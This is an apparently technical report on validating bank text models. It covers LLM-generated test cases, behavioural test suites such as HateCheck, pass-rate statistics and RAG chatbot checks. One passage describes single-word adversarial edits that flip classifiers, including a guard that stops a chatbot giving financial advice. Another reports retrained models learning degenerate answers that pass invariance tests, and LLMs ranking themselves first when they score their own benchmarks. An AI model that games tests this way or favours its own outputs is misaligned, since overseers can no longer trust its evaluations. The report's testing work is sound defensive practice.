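The first step in generating test cases was to group the reviews by subject. An embedding model turned each review into a list of 768 numbers that represented its meaning. Other software compressed these lists and sorted the reviews into five clusters. The clusters closely matched the product categories, with 87% to 97% of each cluster's reviews coming from a single category.

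The researchers then chose ten reviews to represent each cluster, keeping the cluster's mix of positive and negative labels. The most typical reviews included several near-copies, such as "Great album" and "Five Stars Great album". The researchers therefore used maximal marginal relevance, which selects the next review Dᵢ by the rule

MMR = arg max over Dᵢ in R∖S of [ (1 − λ) · Sim₁(Dᵢ, Q) − λ · max over Dⱼ in S of Sim₂(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) ]

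R is the set of candidate reviews, S is the set already chosen, and Q is the cluster's characteristic vocabulary. Sim₁ measures how typical a candidate is, and Sim₂ measures how similar it is to a review already chosen. λ determines how much variety counts, and the researchers set it to 0.5. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.90 to the cluster and 0.95 to a chosen review, while another has 0.60 and 0.20. The first scores −0.025 and the second 0.20, so the rule picks the second. With λ at 0, it would pick the first. The rule compares words rather than meanings, so the final selection for music still contained both "Great album" and "I really like the songs on this cd".

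Next, the researchers gave each of the 50 chosen reviews to Llama 2, a small open chat model, and asked for short, simple one-sentence reviews. From a parent's complaint about an expensive Lego set, it produced "Tiny box for the price! Not worth it." The prompt included a worked example, which had to have the same label as the review because a negative example could make the cases written from a positive review sound negative. The model wrote about four cases per review, or about 200 per run.

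A case may not have the same label as its source. A negative review saying that a toy is well made but too expensive may produce the case "The quality of the toy is pretty good!", which is positive. Similarly, a complaint email that also reports a change of address could produce a case that is not a complaint. Llama 2 therefore labelled every case as positive, negative or hard to decide, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. They found ten errors, mostly in cases that mixed praise and criticism, and removed these hard cases.

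Finally, they clustered the cases by subject to report accuracy for each subject. They ran the whole process three times on the training reviews and three times on the test reviews, and had Llama 2 write five paraphrases of each case. After removing duplicates, they had 474 cases from the test reviews, or 2,825 with paraphrases. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, use much the same steps to write questions for chatbots.

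### Results for four classifiers

The table shows accuracy on the 2015 reviews and on the cases generated from them. The logistic regression and LightGBM, a tree model, use word counts weighted towards rarer words. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model | Real reviews | Generated cases | Generated cases and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.83% | 86.44% | 82.44% |
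| LightGBM | 91.66% | 80.30% | 74.73% |
| DistilBERT | 95.18% | 94.28% | 94.09% |
| BERT | 95.83% | 95.97% | 95.79% |

BERT's lead over LightGBM grew from about 4 points to 21, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A bank that wanted only the most accurate model would have chosen BERT either way. The generated cases would matter more to a bank willing to give up 4 points for a model that is easier to inspect. They suggest that LightGBM may depend on certain words that customers could easily replace, which would be a reason to prefer BERT.

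LightGBM scored between 78% and 82% in the three runs on test reviews, and BERT scored between 94% and 98%, a gap too large to be luck. Smaller differences are less certain, such as DistilBERT's lead of about one case over BERT in one run. The 2,825 cases also provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would, because they all derive from at most 150 reviews.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. LightGBM's accuracy may have fallen partly because the test cases are one sentence long, while most reviews are much longer. A tree model that checks for particular words may find several in a full review but none in a ten-word sentence. Li and colleagues could have tested this by reporting accuracy on real one-sentence reviews. A bank can run the same test on its own short messages, and the result matters more for a chat service than for long emails.

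Word choice may also have contributed. Llama 2 paraphrased "Disappointing read with too much monotony" as "A lackluster reading experience with too much redundancy", which few customers would write. LightGBM lost another 5.6 points when the researchers added the paraphrases. The researchers assumed that each paraphrase kept the original's label, and BERT's steady score suggests that most did. Removing ambiguous cases probably helped the encoders most, since a case that Llama 2 labels correctly is likely to be easy for other neural language models too.

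High scores on these cases are also weak evidence of specific abilities. The BERT model in the CheckList study failed most sentences with a negation at the end, yet the BERT model tested on these cases scored about 96%. The two models had different training data, but the tests differed more. Li and colleagues asked for cases about the subjects a review mentioned, such as "Buggy Gameplay", and never specifically for negation or sarcasm. The method also starts from typical messages. If a bank has few letters from debt advisers, they may not form a cluster, and the model will then write no cases about them. Generated cases are therefore useful alongside tests based on policy and incidents, but are a poor replacement for them.

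### Searching for failures

Some later methods are designed to make a model fail as often as possible. For *AutoTestForge*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B wrote sentence templates, and RoBERTa varied the words. Five classifiers then labelled each case. The software discarded a case as too easy if all five gave the intended label, and GPT-3.5 rewrote it if no more than two did. Four sentiment models failed an average of 30.9% of the final cases, compared with 16.0% of CheckList's cases and 17.8% of those from TestAug, an earlier tool that used GPT-3.

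This comparison is unfair to the older tools. If a model fails 16 of 100 cases and the software discards 50 that the model passed, the failure rate rises to 32% although nobody has found a new fault. Two of the four sentiment models were also among the five that chose the cases, so the software kept some cases because those models had failed them. An automatic grader also rated 31.9% of Claude 3 Opus's cases as low quality after the software had expanded and altered them, up from 0.7% for the originals.

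When the researchers tested four large language models on sentiment, the models failed 35% of the cases based on human-written templates and 20% of the fully generated ones. The generated templates exposed more failures on a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so a bank has reason to use both.

A language model can also edit existing messages for invariance and directional tests. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers 36 relations between a change in the input and the expected output. It uses the open model Hermes 2 for edits that are too complex for ordinary code. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) describes a search for the combination of edits that reveals the most failures at the lowest cost. This could save money when a bank pays a supplier per token,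 but it matters less for an encoder that runs on the bank's own computers.

In adversarial generation, software keeps altering a text until the classifier gets it wrong. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, allowed only one word to change. They defined κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts that a model gets wrong when the word w replaces one of the existing words. The model's robustness is then

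ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) · Σ κ(w)

where the sum runs over all |V| words in the vocabulary. A value of 1 means that no single replacement changes any result. BERT scored 0.91 on news topics and 0.84 on film reviews. The most powerful words could change the result for up to 39% of the news items and 49% of the reviews.

The researchers then tried the 50 most powerful words in every position and used a sentence encoder and BERT to select edits that were fluent and close to the original meaning. BERT ordinarily classified 93.7% of the news items and 87.7% of the film reviews correctly. Among those correctly classified texts, the researchers found a successful edit for 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the reviews. People who read the edited texts judged that only 87% of the news items and 93% of the reviews had kept their original label, so some of the apparent failures were correct responses to a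 changed meaning.

*A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a possible use in banking, testing the classifier that stops a chatbot from giving financial advice. For the complaint detector, these success rates would greatly overstate the problem, because customers do not try 50 words in every position. The method suits staff surveillance better, since a trader may deliberately look for wording that avoids an alert. Retraining BERT on such edits reduced the success rate to 33.7% on news but only to 61.8% on film reviews.

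### Generated cases can be too easy

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, one on negation and one on quantities. After many rounds of prompt revision, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions were valid. The final prompt for quantities had produced only valid questions in a trial of 16, so a small trial can be misleading.

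Even the valid generated questions were usually easier than the human-written ones. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the human-written negation questions correctly and 84.1% of the generated ones. It ranked last of five models on the human-written set and first on the generated set. The samples were small, so chance may explain part of this reversal, but it is a reason not to use generated cases to choose between models of similar strength. Specialists often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely. A reviewer who checks only whether cases are valid may therefore approve a test that is too easy.

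The choice of generator also matters. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), tests written by Llama 4 Maverick ranked models much as human-written tests did, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.74 for tests written by GPT-4.1 mini, whose questions in this case were so easy that every model scored close to 100%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably write fewer invalid cases than any of these generators, but Gill and colleagues point out that a more valid test is not necessarily harder.

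### Checking generated cases

If the hypothetical bank wants 3,000 generated cases for its complaint detector, it should first choose a generator unrelated to the model under test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and score a translation test. Each model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when a separate measure did the scoring, and the researchers expect little of it in widely used languages such as English. The bias is therefore a minor concern for a BERT-type detector, but a validator testing a prompted model should use a generator from another supplier. If the developers used a language model to label or write training messages, the validator should avoid that model too.

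Comparing raw scores on tests from two generators will not reveal such bias, because one test may be harder. *Silencer* (2025) therefore measures each model's performance relative to a fixed set of reference models. The bank could use its word-count regression and its challenger model as references.

The validator should then remove duplicates, including near-copies of training messages. In the Wells Fargo study, the three runs on test reviews produced 596 cases, of which 122 were duplicates. The validator should also record which customer message each remaining case came from, so that 60 variations on one email are not counted as 60 separate failures.

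Next, two complaints handlers should separately label a random sample of 300 cases without seeing the generator's labels or the detector's scores. If they find 12 wrong labels, the error rate is 4%, with an interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%, and about 120 of the 3,000 cases would be mislabelled. If the detector fails 150 cases, most of those failures could be labelling errors, so the handlers should read all 150 before anyone reports a failure rate. Having a different language model label the cases first can save time. Li and colleagues used Llama 2 to both generate and label cases, but suggest having several models check one another's labels in future.

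The bank shouldn't delete cases that the handlers disagree on. Real customers send polite, mixed and half-resolved complaints, and a test set without them will make the detector look better than it is. The validator should keep these cases in a separate set, report how many there are and refer them to the head of complaints.

To check realism, the validator can train a small classifier to tell generated messages from real ones. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) includes this method among its measures of quality. The two sets should be equal in size, and their messages should be similar in length so that the classifier can't rely on length alone. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier can't tell the sets apart. If accuracy reaches 95%, the validator should find out why. The generated messages may, for example, never contain a misspelling or an account number, in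 which case the bank can change the prompt or edit real messages instead.

The validator should also check whether the generated cases are as difficult as real ones, and can do this by running the bank's old keyword list and the word-count regression on both. If the keyword list catches 95% of the generated complaints but only 50% of real ones, the generator is probably writing complaints that use obvious words such as "unacceptable". The validator should then ask for complaints that contain none of the listed words, and have the handlers label the new cases in the same way.

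## What behavioural test results prove

Once the complaints handlers have checked the test cases, the validator runs the detector on them and calculates a pass rate for each test. How much a pass rate proves, even one of 100% on 300 cases, depends on how similar the cases are to one another and to real messages, and on whether the developers had already seen the cases.

### How to read a pass rate

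Suppose the detector passes all 300 cases of a negation test. Its true failure rate on such cases could still be above zero, because 300 cases can easily miss a rare failure. If the failure rate is p and the n cases are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 cases, the bound is about 1%.

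Cases are independent if the result on one does not help to predict the result on another. This is rarely true of cases from the same template. A detector that flags "I'm not happy with the delay on my mortgage" will probably flag the same sentence about a credit card. Statisticians have the same problem when they survey several people in each household, and they correct for it by calculating an effective number of cases:

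n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same template. If the 300 cases come from 10 templates, m is 30. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the effective number of cases is 300/15.5, or about 19. Using 19 in place of 300 in the first formula gives an approximate upper bound of 14%.

| Suite with no failures | Assumed ρ | Effective number of cases | Upper bound on failure rate |
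|---|---|---|---|
| 300 independent cases | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 cases from 10 templates | 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 300 cases from 10 templates | 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 300 cases from 10 templates | 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 3,000 cases from 10 templates | 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 300 cases from 100 templates | 0.5 | 150 | 2.0% |

Adding cases to the same templates hardly helps, because the effective number of cases cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, a limit of 20 in this example. Writing more templates helps a great deal because it raises that limit.

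The value of 0.5 is only an assumption. The correlation is

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where q is the probability that two cases from the same template both fail. If the detector fails 30 of the 300 cases and all 30 come from one template, ρ is 1. If it fails three cases from each template, ρ is about 0. But if it fails none, the estimates of p and q are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, so nobody can estimate ρ from a suite with no failures. The validator can run the suite on a weaker model, such as the word-count regression, and borrow its correlation, although the two models may fail in different patterns. It is more cautious to set ρ to 1, which amounts to counting templates instead of cases.

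The correction matters for published results. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presented a suite of 3,728 short test cases for models that detect hate speech. Hate speech resembles complaints in that it is rare, depends on a definition and is often expressed indirectly. Google's Perspective, a commercial moderation service, correctly classified all 140 cases of one kind of threat. If those cases are treated as independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.1%. However, they probably come from 20 templates, each filled in for seven groups of people, and with a ρ of 0.5 the bound rises to about 8%.

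A single pass rate for a whole suite means very little, because it depends on how many cases each test contains. Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases in HateCheck and 48.2% of the others, or 76.6% overall. Hateful cases make up 69% of the suite. If they made up half, Perspective's overall rate would fall to about 69%. The validator should therefore report the result of each test separately, with its number of templates.

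### Turning a failure rate into missed complaints

A complaints manager cannot do much with the news that the detector fails 30% of the cases in one test. The validator can convert the figure into customers affected:

missed complaints a year = N × s × f

N is the number of complaints a year, s is the share of them that contain the construction, and f is the failure rate. If 2% of the bank's 40,000 complaints contain the construction, that is 800 complaints. At a failure rate of 30%, the model misses about 240 more complaints a year than one that always handled the construction correctly. The 3,200 misses that the validator estimated from held-out messages already include these 240, because a random sample contains the construction as often as customers use it.

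The conversion changes which weaknesses look serious, as three invented results show.

| Weakness | Failure rate | Share of complaints | Missed complaints a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half Spanish | 80% | 0.1% | 32 |
| Sarcasm | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| A problem described without any word of displeasure | 25% | 6% | 600 |

The test with the lowest failure rate accounts for the most missed complaints. The bank should still not ignore the 32 missed complaints that all come from one small group of customers, because the model would miss four out of five of that group's complaints.

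The failure rate and the share of complaints containing the construction are both uncertain. If the validator found the construction in eight of the 400 complaints in the test sample, the estimated share is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 3.9%. Even if the failure rate were exactly 30%, the number of missed complaints could range from about 120 to 470.

The calculation also assumes that the detector fails at the same rate on real messages as on test cases, which is often doubtful. The BERT model tested in CheckList handled negation far better in real reviews than in the test sentences. To check this assumption, the validator can search the bank's messages for the construction, have the handlers label the results, and count how many of the real complaints the detector missed. If it missed six of 60, the failure rate is 10% and the estimate falls from 240 to 80, with an interval of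 roughly 40 to 160. The search has to cover all incoming messages, because the complaints log leaves out the complaints that staff overlooked.

### Do suites predict failures on real text?

The best evidence on this also comes from hate speech. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The researchers, who included Röttger, then tested public models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, which covers six of the languages. Average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all thresholds, averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives the English results.

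| System | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 88.5% | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Aya 23 8B, prompted | 87.4% | 36.1% | 3.5% |
| Best open-source classifier | 82.2% | 38.2% | 9.0% |

The fall is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that ranked texts at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% in the English version of HateCheck and 0.4% in the English tweets. Perspective's 10.1% is therefore about 25 times better than chance, while its 95.1% is only 1.4 times better. But the low figure is the one that matters to a moderator who has to read the flagged tweets. A bank whose test suite is mostly complaints, but whose incoming messages are only 4% complaints, faces the same problem.

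The suite was more useful for ranking systems. In all six languages, the system with the highest HateCheck score also did best on the random tweets. Perspective was the top system in five of the six, so this is weaker support than six separate successes would be. The agreement was poorer further down the ranking. The open-source classifier came last on the English suite but second on the English tweets.

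HateCheck also identified some of the kinds of error that other studies found. In 2020, Perspective correctly classified only 16% to 18% of HateCheck's cases in which someone quotes or mentions hate speech to condemn it. Tonneau and colleagues read the neutral tweets to which the best models had wrongly given very high scores and found that many mentioned hate speech. Perspective was also less accurate on implicit insults than on openly expressed hatred. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, likewise reports that the services missed implicit hate particularly often. The systems and years differ, so this agreement is only suggestive.

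The suite did not reveal one of the main problems, false alarms on tweets that were merely offensive. Perspective correctly classified 98% of HateCheck's cases of harmless swearing, yet among the random English tweets it scored highest, merely offensive ones outnumbered hateful ones. This is partly because offensive tweets were far more common than hateful ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In the running example, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of the 960,000 routine messages raises 9,600 false alarms a year, although a 99% pass rate on a test of routine messages would look excellent.

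Behavioural test suites seem better at identifying kinds of error than at predicting how often they occur. This supports searching real messages for the same kind of error after a failed test, but not using the pass rate to estimate performance.

### Easy cases and missing ones

A test suite can only cover abilities that someone thought of, and the people who build it usually leave out the hardest ones on purpose. Röttger and colleagues listed 59 abilities after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate and reviewing earlier research, but kept only 29. They dropped abilities that depend on context outside the message, and those on which people disagree about the right answer, such as recognising hateful jokes. They then had five people label every case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, so the researchers removed all 173 cases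 made from the same templates as those 22.

These steps are sensible, but they remove the kind of text that models find hardest. Tonneau and colleagues found that the three labellers disagreed significantly more often on the hateful tweets the models missed than on hateful tweets in general. HateCheck's cases also average only nine words. A bank whose test suite contains only clear, single-sentence cases should expect a model's pass rate to be well above its recall on real messages.

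Some behavioural tests are almost impossible for a model to fail. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, examined CheckList's directional tests for sentiment models. In some of these tests, a model fails only if an edit makes it more confident. The tested model's average confidence was already 97%, so it had almost no room to rise. The validator should check how far the scores could have moved before counting such cases as passes.

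A gap in coverage can be as small as a word missing from a template. By 2025, HateCheck had become easy for the best systems. In *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's moderation service, with its categories limited to hate, had an F1 of 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The researchers then put three new groups into the same templates: homeless people, Trump voters and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits).

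| System, hate categories only | F1 on HateCheck | F1 with the new groups |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.887 | 0.420 |
| Perspective | 0.851 | 0.143 |

The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and they added the new groups to that system's written policy before testing it. The other suppliers may never have intended to protect these groups. If so, many of the "failures" reflect a different policy, not a weakness in the model. For a bank, the closest equivalent is a new product. A detector that recognises complaints about seven existing accounts may not recognise the same complaint about an eighth, even though the bank's policy would clearly require it to.

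Test results also depend on how the suite defines the category it tests. HateCheck treats "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful because capitalists are not a protected group. Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups as hate, and these made up 66% of the hate in their German sample. A model could follow HateCheck's definition perfectly and still miss most of the hate in that sample. A bank that receives test results from a vendor should therefore ask how the vendor defined a complaint.

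The validator can estimate coverage by comparing the suite with real errors. Suppose the handlers try to match each of the 32 complaints the detector missed in the test sample with a test in the suite. If 12 have no match, more than a third of the known misses are of kinds the suite does not cover.

### When developers have seen the tests

Once developers have trained the model on cases like those in a failed test, a higher pass rate on that test no longer shows much about how the model handles other inputs.

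Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) measured this effect in *Checking HateCheck*. They trained BERT models on real tweets, then on part of HateCheck, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose sharply on new cases of the abilities covered in training. It also rose on a single ability or group of people withheld from training, but not on a withheld class of related abilities, such as everything involving negation. Performance on real tweets fell significantly. For one tweet containing a homophobic slur, the predicted probability of being hateful fell from 98% to 0.2%.

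In a 2023 study of CheckList's suites, further training on suite cases alone reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on real film reviews from 91.7% to 82.3%. For a model that finds answers in Wikipedia passages, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of the question-answering models trained this way had learned to reply to real questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing, which helps pass tests that require the same answer before and after an edit. They still passed nearly all of the minimum functionality tests.

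A bank would notice a collapse to 3.8%, and it can largely avoid one by mixing real examples into the additional training. When Luz de Araujo and Roth did this, accuracy was 90.8% on film reviews and 83.4% on the questions. The benefit for untested abilities remained uncertain, because on withheld classes of ability, a score combining suite results with ordinary accuracy rose from 72.9 to 80.4 for sentiment but fell from 67.6 to 63.5 for question answering.

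A small loss of recall is more likely to escape notice. Suppose retraining raises the complaint detector's pass rate on negation tests from 70% to 98%, but lowers its recall on held-out messages from 92% to 90%. The bank would then miss about 800 more complaints a year despite the better test result. After every fix, the validator should therefore run the old and new versions on the same held-out messages and compare them as it would a model and its challenger.

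These experiments also show that a secret test set needs templates the developers haven't seen, because models improve most easily on new cases from templates they have seen. The set also needs to cover at least a few kinds of ability that the developers don't know the validator will test. When reporting a failure, the validator can describe it and give two or three examples without handing over the whole test. Each round of feedback still reveals something about the test, so the validator has to keep writing new cases.

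### The dispute over conceptual soundness

Practitioners classify behavioural tests in different ways. Li and colleagues, including Sudjianto, argue that such tests can help evaluate conceptual soundness, but Sudjianto and Zhang place invariance and noise-sensitivity tests under outcomes analysis in their guide to validation practice. The classification matters because a bank that accepts the tests as evidence of a sound design may be tempted to shorten the rest of the design review.

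Behavioural test results arguably count as evidence of conceptual soundness because they can test the developers' reasons for choosing a design. The developers chose an encoder for its ability to use word order and context. Held-out data cannot establish that the finished model has this ability, because a real complaint contains many clues at once and the model may have used any of them. A test that changes only the negation in a complaint checks the ability directly. If the model fails, the developers' argument for the design is weakened, even if recall is high.

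Opponents reply that a behavioural test compares outputs with expected answers, just as outcomes analysis does, and that only the source of the messages differs. Any finite set of correct answers is compatible with many internal mechanisms, some of them absurd. In HateCheck, for example, Perspective correctly classified 96.4% of hateful cases such as "[group] lives do not matter", but only 3.8% of cases where negation made a sentence harmless, as in "No [group] deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial product, scored 2.9% on the first test and 96.2% on the second. Perspective flagged nearly everything in these two tests and SiftNinja flagged almost nothing, so each passed one of them without being able to handle negation.

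The wording of the guidance gives each side some support. In the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe outcomes analysis as a comparison with "corresponding real-world outcomes". A sentence that a validator invented has no real-world outcome, and an invariance test compares two outputs with each other. On a literal reading, therefore, most behavioural tests are not outcomes analysis. The agencies also list developmental testing among what a validator assesses under conceptual soundness, but they add that outcomes analysis can include testing during development, so the same test could come under both headings. Tests that the validator writes after development do not clearly count as developmental testing.

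The 2011 letter gave the first side slightly more support. It included a review of the "empirical evidence supporting the methods used" under conceptual soundness, and the Federal Reserve described testing as a way to evaluate a model's limitations and assumptions. Neither document prevents a bank from using behavioural tests as evidence about design or suggests that passing them is sufficient.

What decides the matter is whether a particular test could tell the right reason from the likely wrong ones. Suppose the validator considers two explanations equally likely at the start: either the detector handles negation, or it merely reacts to the word "not". If a is the chance of passing the test under the first explanation and b the chance under the second, then after a pass the probability that the detector handles negation is

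a / (a + b)

Suppose a complaint detector is equally likely to handle negation or merely react to the word "not". If it handles negation, it might have a 95% chance of passing any fair test. If it only reacts to "not", it might still have a 90% chance of passing a test that contains only grievances, such as "I'm not happy with the fee". Passing that test raises the probability that the detector handles negation from 50% to only 51%. If the test also includes routine messages, such as "It's not urgent, but when does the new fee start?", a detector that only reacts to "not" might have a 5% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the probability to 95%.

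Well-designed contrasts can provide evidence of conceptual soundness, but most simple pass rates cannot. Even a good contrast provides evidence only against the wrong reasons that the validator thought of. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about their own suite, where a good result reveals only the absence of a particular weakness. Explanation methods cannot be relied on to rule out the remaining wrong reasons, because they often misrepresent how the model works. Nor would a negation test uncover a footer that gives away the label, or labels that repeat the staff's mistakes. A bank can reasonably put behavioural tests in the conceptual soundness chapter of its validation report, next to the design claims they test, as long as it also examines the data and labels.

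### Matching claims to evidence

The table sets out what a validator would need for each claim about the complaint detector.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The detector has a particular weakness | Failures on clear cases whose labels two handlers have confirmed | How many customers the weakness affects |
| It fails less than 1% of a certain kind of test case | No failures in at least 300 independent cases, or in a larger number after correcting for templates | Its failure rate on real messages of that kind |
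| A weakness causes about 80 missed complaints a year | The failure rate on real complaints with the construction, and the share of complaints that contain it | The figure after customers, products or channels change |
| It can handle negation | Passes on contrasting cases, from templates the developers have not seen | Whether it relies on some other cue that nobody considered |
| An encoder is a sound choice for the task | The design review, a comparison with a simpler model, and contrasting cases for the abilities that justified the choice | Whether the same design would suit another task |
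| It catches at least 90% of complaints | Recall on a random sample of recent, labelled messages, with the lower end of the interval above 90% | Recall on kinds of complaint too rare to appear in the sample |
| Retraining fixed a weakness | Passes on new, secret tests, with no loss of recall on held-out messages | Effects on abilities outside the tests |
| It does not disadvantage a group of customers | Identity swaps with a control, and similar recall on real complaints from each group | Differences too small for the samples to detect |

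No set of behavioural tests can support the broader claims that the detector has no other serious weaknesses or that it will perform equally well on messages unlike those the bank has tested, so the table has no row for either. If the model's owner wants to make either claim in the approval papers, the validator should replace it with a list of the abilities tested, the number of templates for each, and the kinds of message not yet tested.

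## Validating generative text models

The complaint detector gives every message a score, so a validator can compare its output with a label. Suppose the bank also wants a generative model to summarise customer calls and a chatbot to answer questions about fees and loans. Many summaries of one call can be right, so the validator has to write down what an acceptable summary must and must not contain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues score summaries separately for completeness, hallucination and fluency. This is sensible because a summary can be fluent and true in every sentence but still omit that the customer lost a job.

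A generative model usually chooses each token partly at random, so a customer who asks the same question twice may get a right answer and then a wrong one. The answer also depends on the prompt and any documents the software supplies with it, so rewording an instruction or uploading a new fee leaflet changes the system even though the model's weights stay the same. Staff can also use such a model for tasks nobody specified. A complaint detector can only score messages, but a tool that summarises calls may draft a letter refusing a refund if an agent asks for one.

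### The system under test

Many bank chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): they search a collection of the bank's documents, add the passages they find to the prompt and have the model answer from them. The system under test therefore consists of the model, the prompt, the search, the filters that block some inputs or outputs, and any person who checks the text before someone relies on it.

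Suppose the validator puts 10,000 questions to the chatbot. The search finds the right page for 9,500 of them, and the model answers 98% of these correctly, which leaves 190 wrong answers. For the other 500, the model gives 300 wrong answers and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. In total, the chatbot gives 490 wrong answers, or 4.9%, and 61% of them follow a failed search. If the model answered correctly every time the search found the right page, the chatbot would still give 300 wrong answers.

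Testing the parts separately helps the bank decide what to fix. But approval should depend on the errors that remain after the last step, once the chatbot's filter has run or the agent has corrected the call summary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that the development and production environments may give different outputs for the same prompt and settings, so validators may need to compare the two.

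### Eleven reviews for a generative model

Bhattacharyya and colleagues, all at Wells Fargo, keep the structure of SR 11-7 and extend it to generative models. They propose six reviews of conceptual soundness and five of outcomes analysis. The right-hand column of the table shows how each review applies to the call summariser.

| Part | Review | Check for the call summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Literature and choice of model | Known weaknesses of the base model on long conversations |
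| Conceptual soundness | Data quality | Whether the sample covers all kinds of call, and whether personal data could leak |
| Conceptual soundness | Model specification | Reasons for the prompt and settings, and whether the longest calls fit the model's input limit |
| Conceptual soundness | Explainability | Whether staff can trace each statement to a line of the transcript |
| Conceptual soundness | Fairness | Whether summaries omit more for some groups of customers |
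| Conceptual soundness | Benchmarking | Whether copying key sentences from the transcript would work as well |
| Outcomes analysis | Performance and replication | Completeness and accuracy, and whether the bank can reproduce an output |
| Outcomes analysis | Robustness | Whether misspellings in the transcript change the meaning of the summary |
| Outcomes analysis | Weakness detection | Kinds of call that get unusually poor summaries |
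| Outcomes analysis | Hallucination | Statements that the transcript does not support |
| Outcomes analysis | Toxicity | Insulting or unsuitable language |

Benchmarking may be the most valuable of the six soundness reviews. Software that copies sentences from the transcript can't invent a payment promise, though it can leave things out. If agents find these extracts nearly as useful as generated summaries, the bank can avoid most of the hallucination risk by using them instead. Explainability is the least developed of the six reviews. Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that explaining a generative model's overall behaviour needs considerable research, and suggest behavioural testing as one direction.

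The framework is a checklist. It contains no thresholds and no results from a real model, so a bank that adopts it still has to decide how many unsupported statements to accept.

### Human-calibrated automated testing

Sudjianto and colleagues offer more detailed methods, aimed mainly at RAG systems. They argue for testing such systems because a fixed collection of documents limits the answers the system should give. They generate test questions much as Li and colleagues generated test cases, but from the bank's documents instead of customer reviews. Some questions can be answered with a single fact, while others require combining several documents or drawing an inference.

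Questions written this way tend to cover only what the documents answer, often in the documents' own words, which makes the search easier. Customers ask about an "exit fee" when the leaflet's term is "early repayment charge", or about something no leaflet covers. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore add misspelled, misleading and off-topic questions. The bank should also add questions from its call records.

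They then score each answer with four measures: whether the retrieved passages address the question (context relevancy), whether the passages support the answer (groundedness), whether the answer covers what the passages contain (completeness), and whether it addresses the question (answer relevancy). All four can use the same calculation. For groundedness it is

groundedness = (1/k) · Σᵢ maxⱼ Sim(aᵢ, cⱼ)

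where a₁ to aₖ are the sentences of the answer, the cⱼ are the sentences of the retrieved passages, and Sim is cosine similarity. Each sentence of the answer gets the similarity of its closest match, and the score is the average. If four sentences score 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30, the average is a respectable 0.75, although the fourth sentence may be invented. The lowest value is therefore more useful for finding hallucinations.

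Similarity scores are a poor way to check figures. If the leaflet gives the early repayment charge as 1% and the chatbot gives it as 2%, the two sentences differ by one digit and will probably score as nearly identical. Sudjianto and colleagues also use natural language inference, in which a separate model checks whether the passages imply or contradict the answer. This method is better suited to detecting wrong figures and missing negations.

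The researchers' additional measure of completeness is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one set of sentences into another. A low value should mean that the answer covers the source. As a shortcut, they suggest averaging the distances between all pairs of sentences, but this average can miss omissions. Suppose a transcript has two sentences, one about a lost job and one about a new card, at a distance of 0.8 from each other. A summary with both has a Wasserstein distance of 0 from the transcript, and a summary with only the card has one of 0.4. The average is 0.4 for both summaries. A bank that uses this measure should therefore do the full calculation.

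### Calibrating scores to human judgement

A groundedness score of 0.75 means little until someone compares it with human judgements. Sudjianto and colleagues make this comparison in two stages, each with its own sample of answers that people have labelled, for example as grounded or not.

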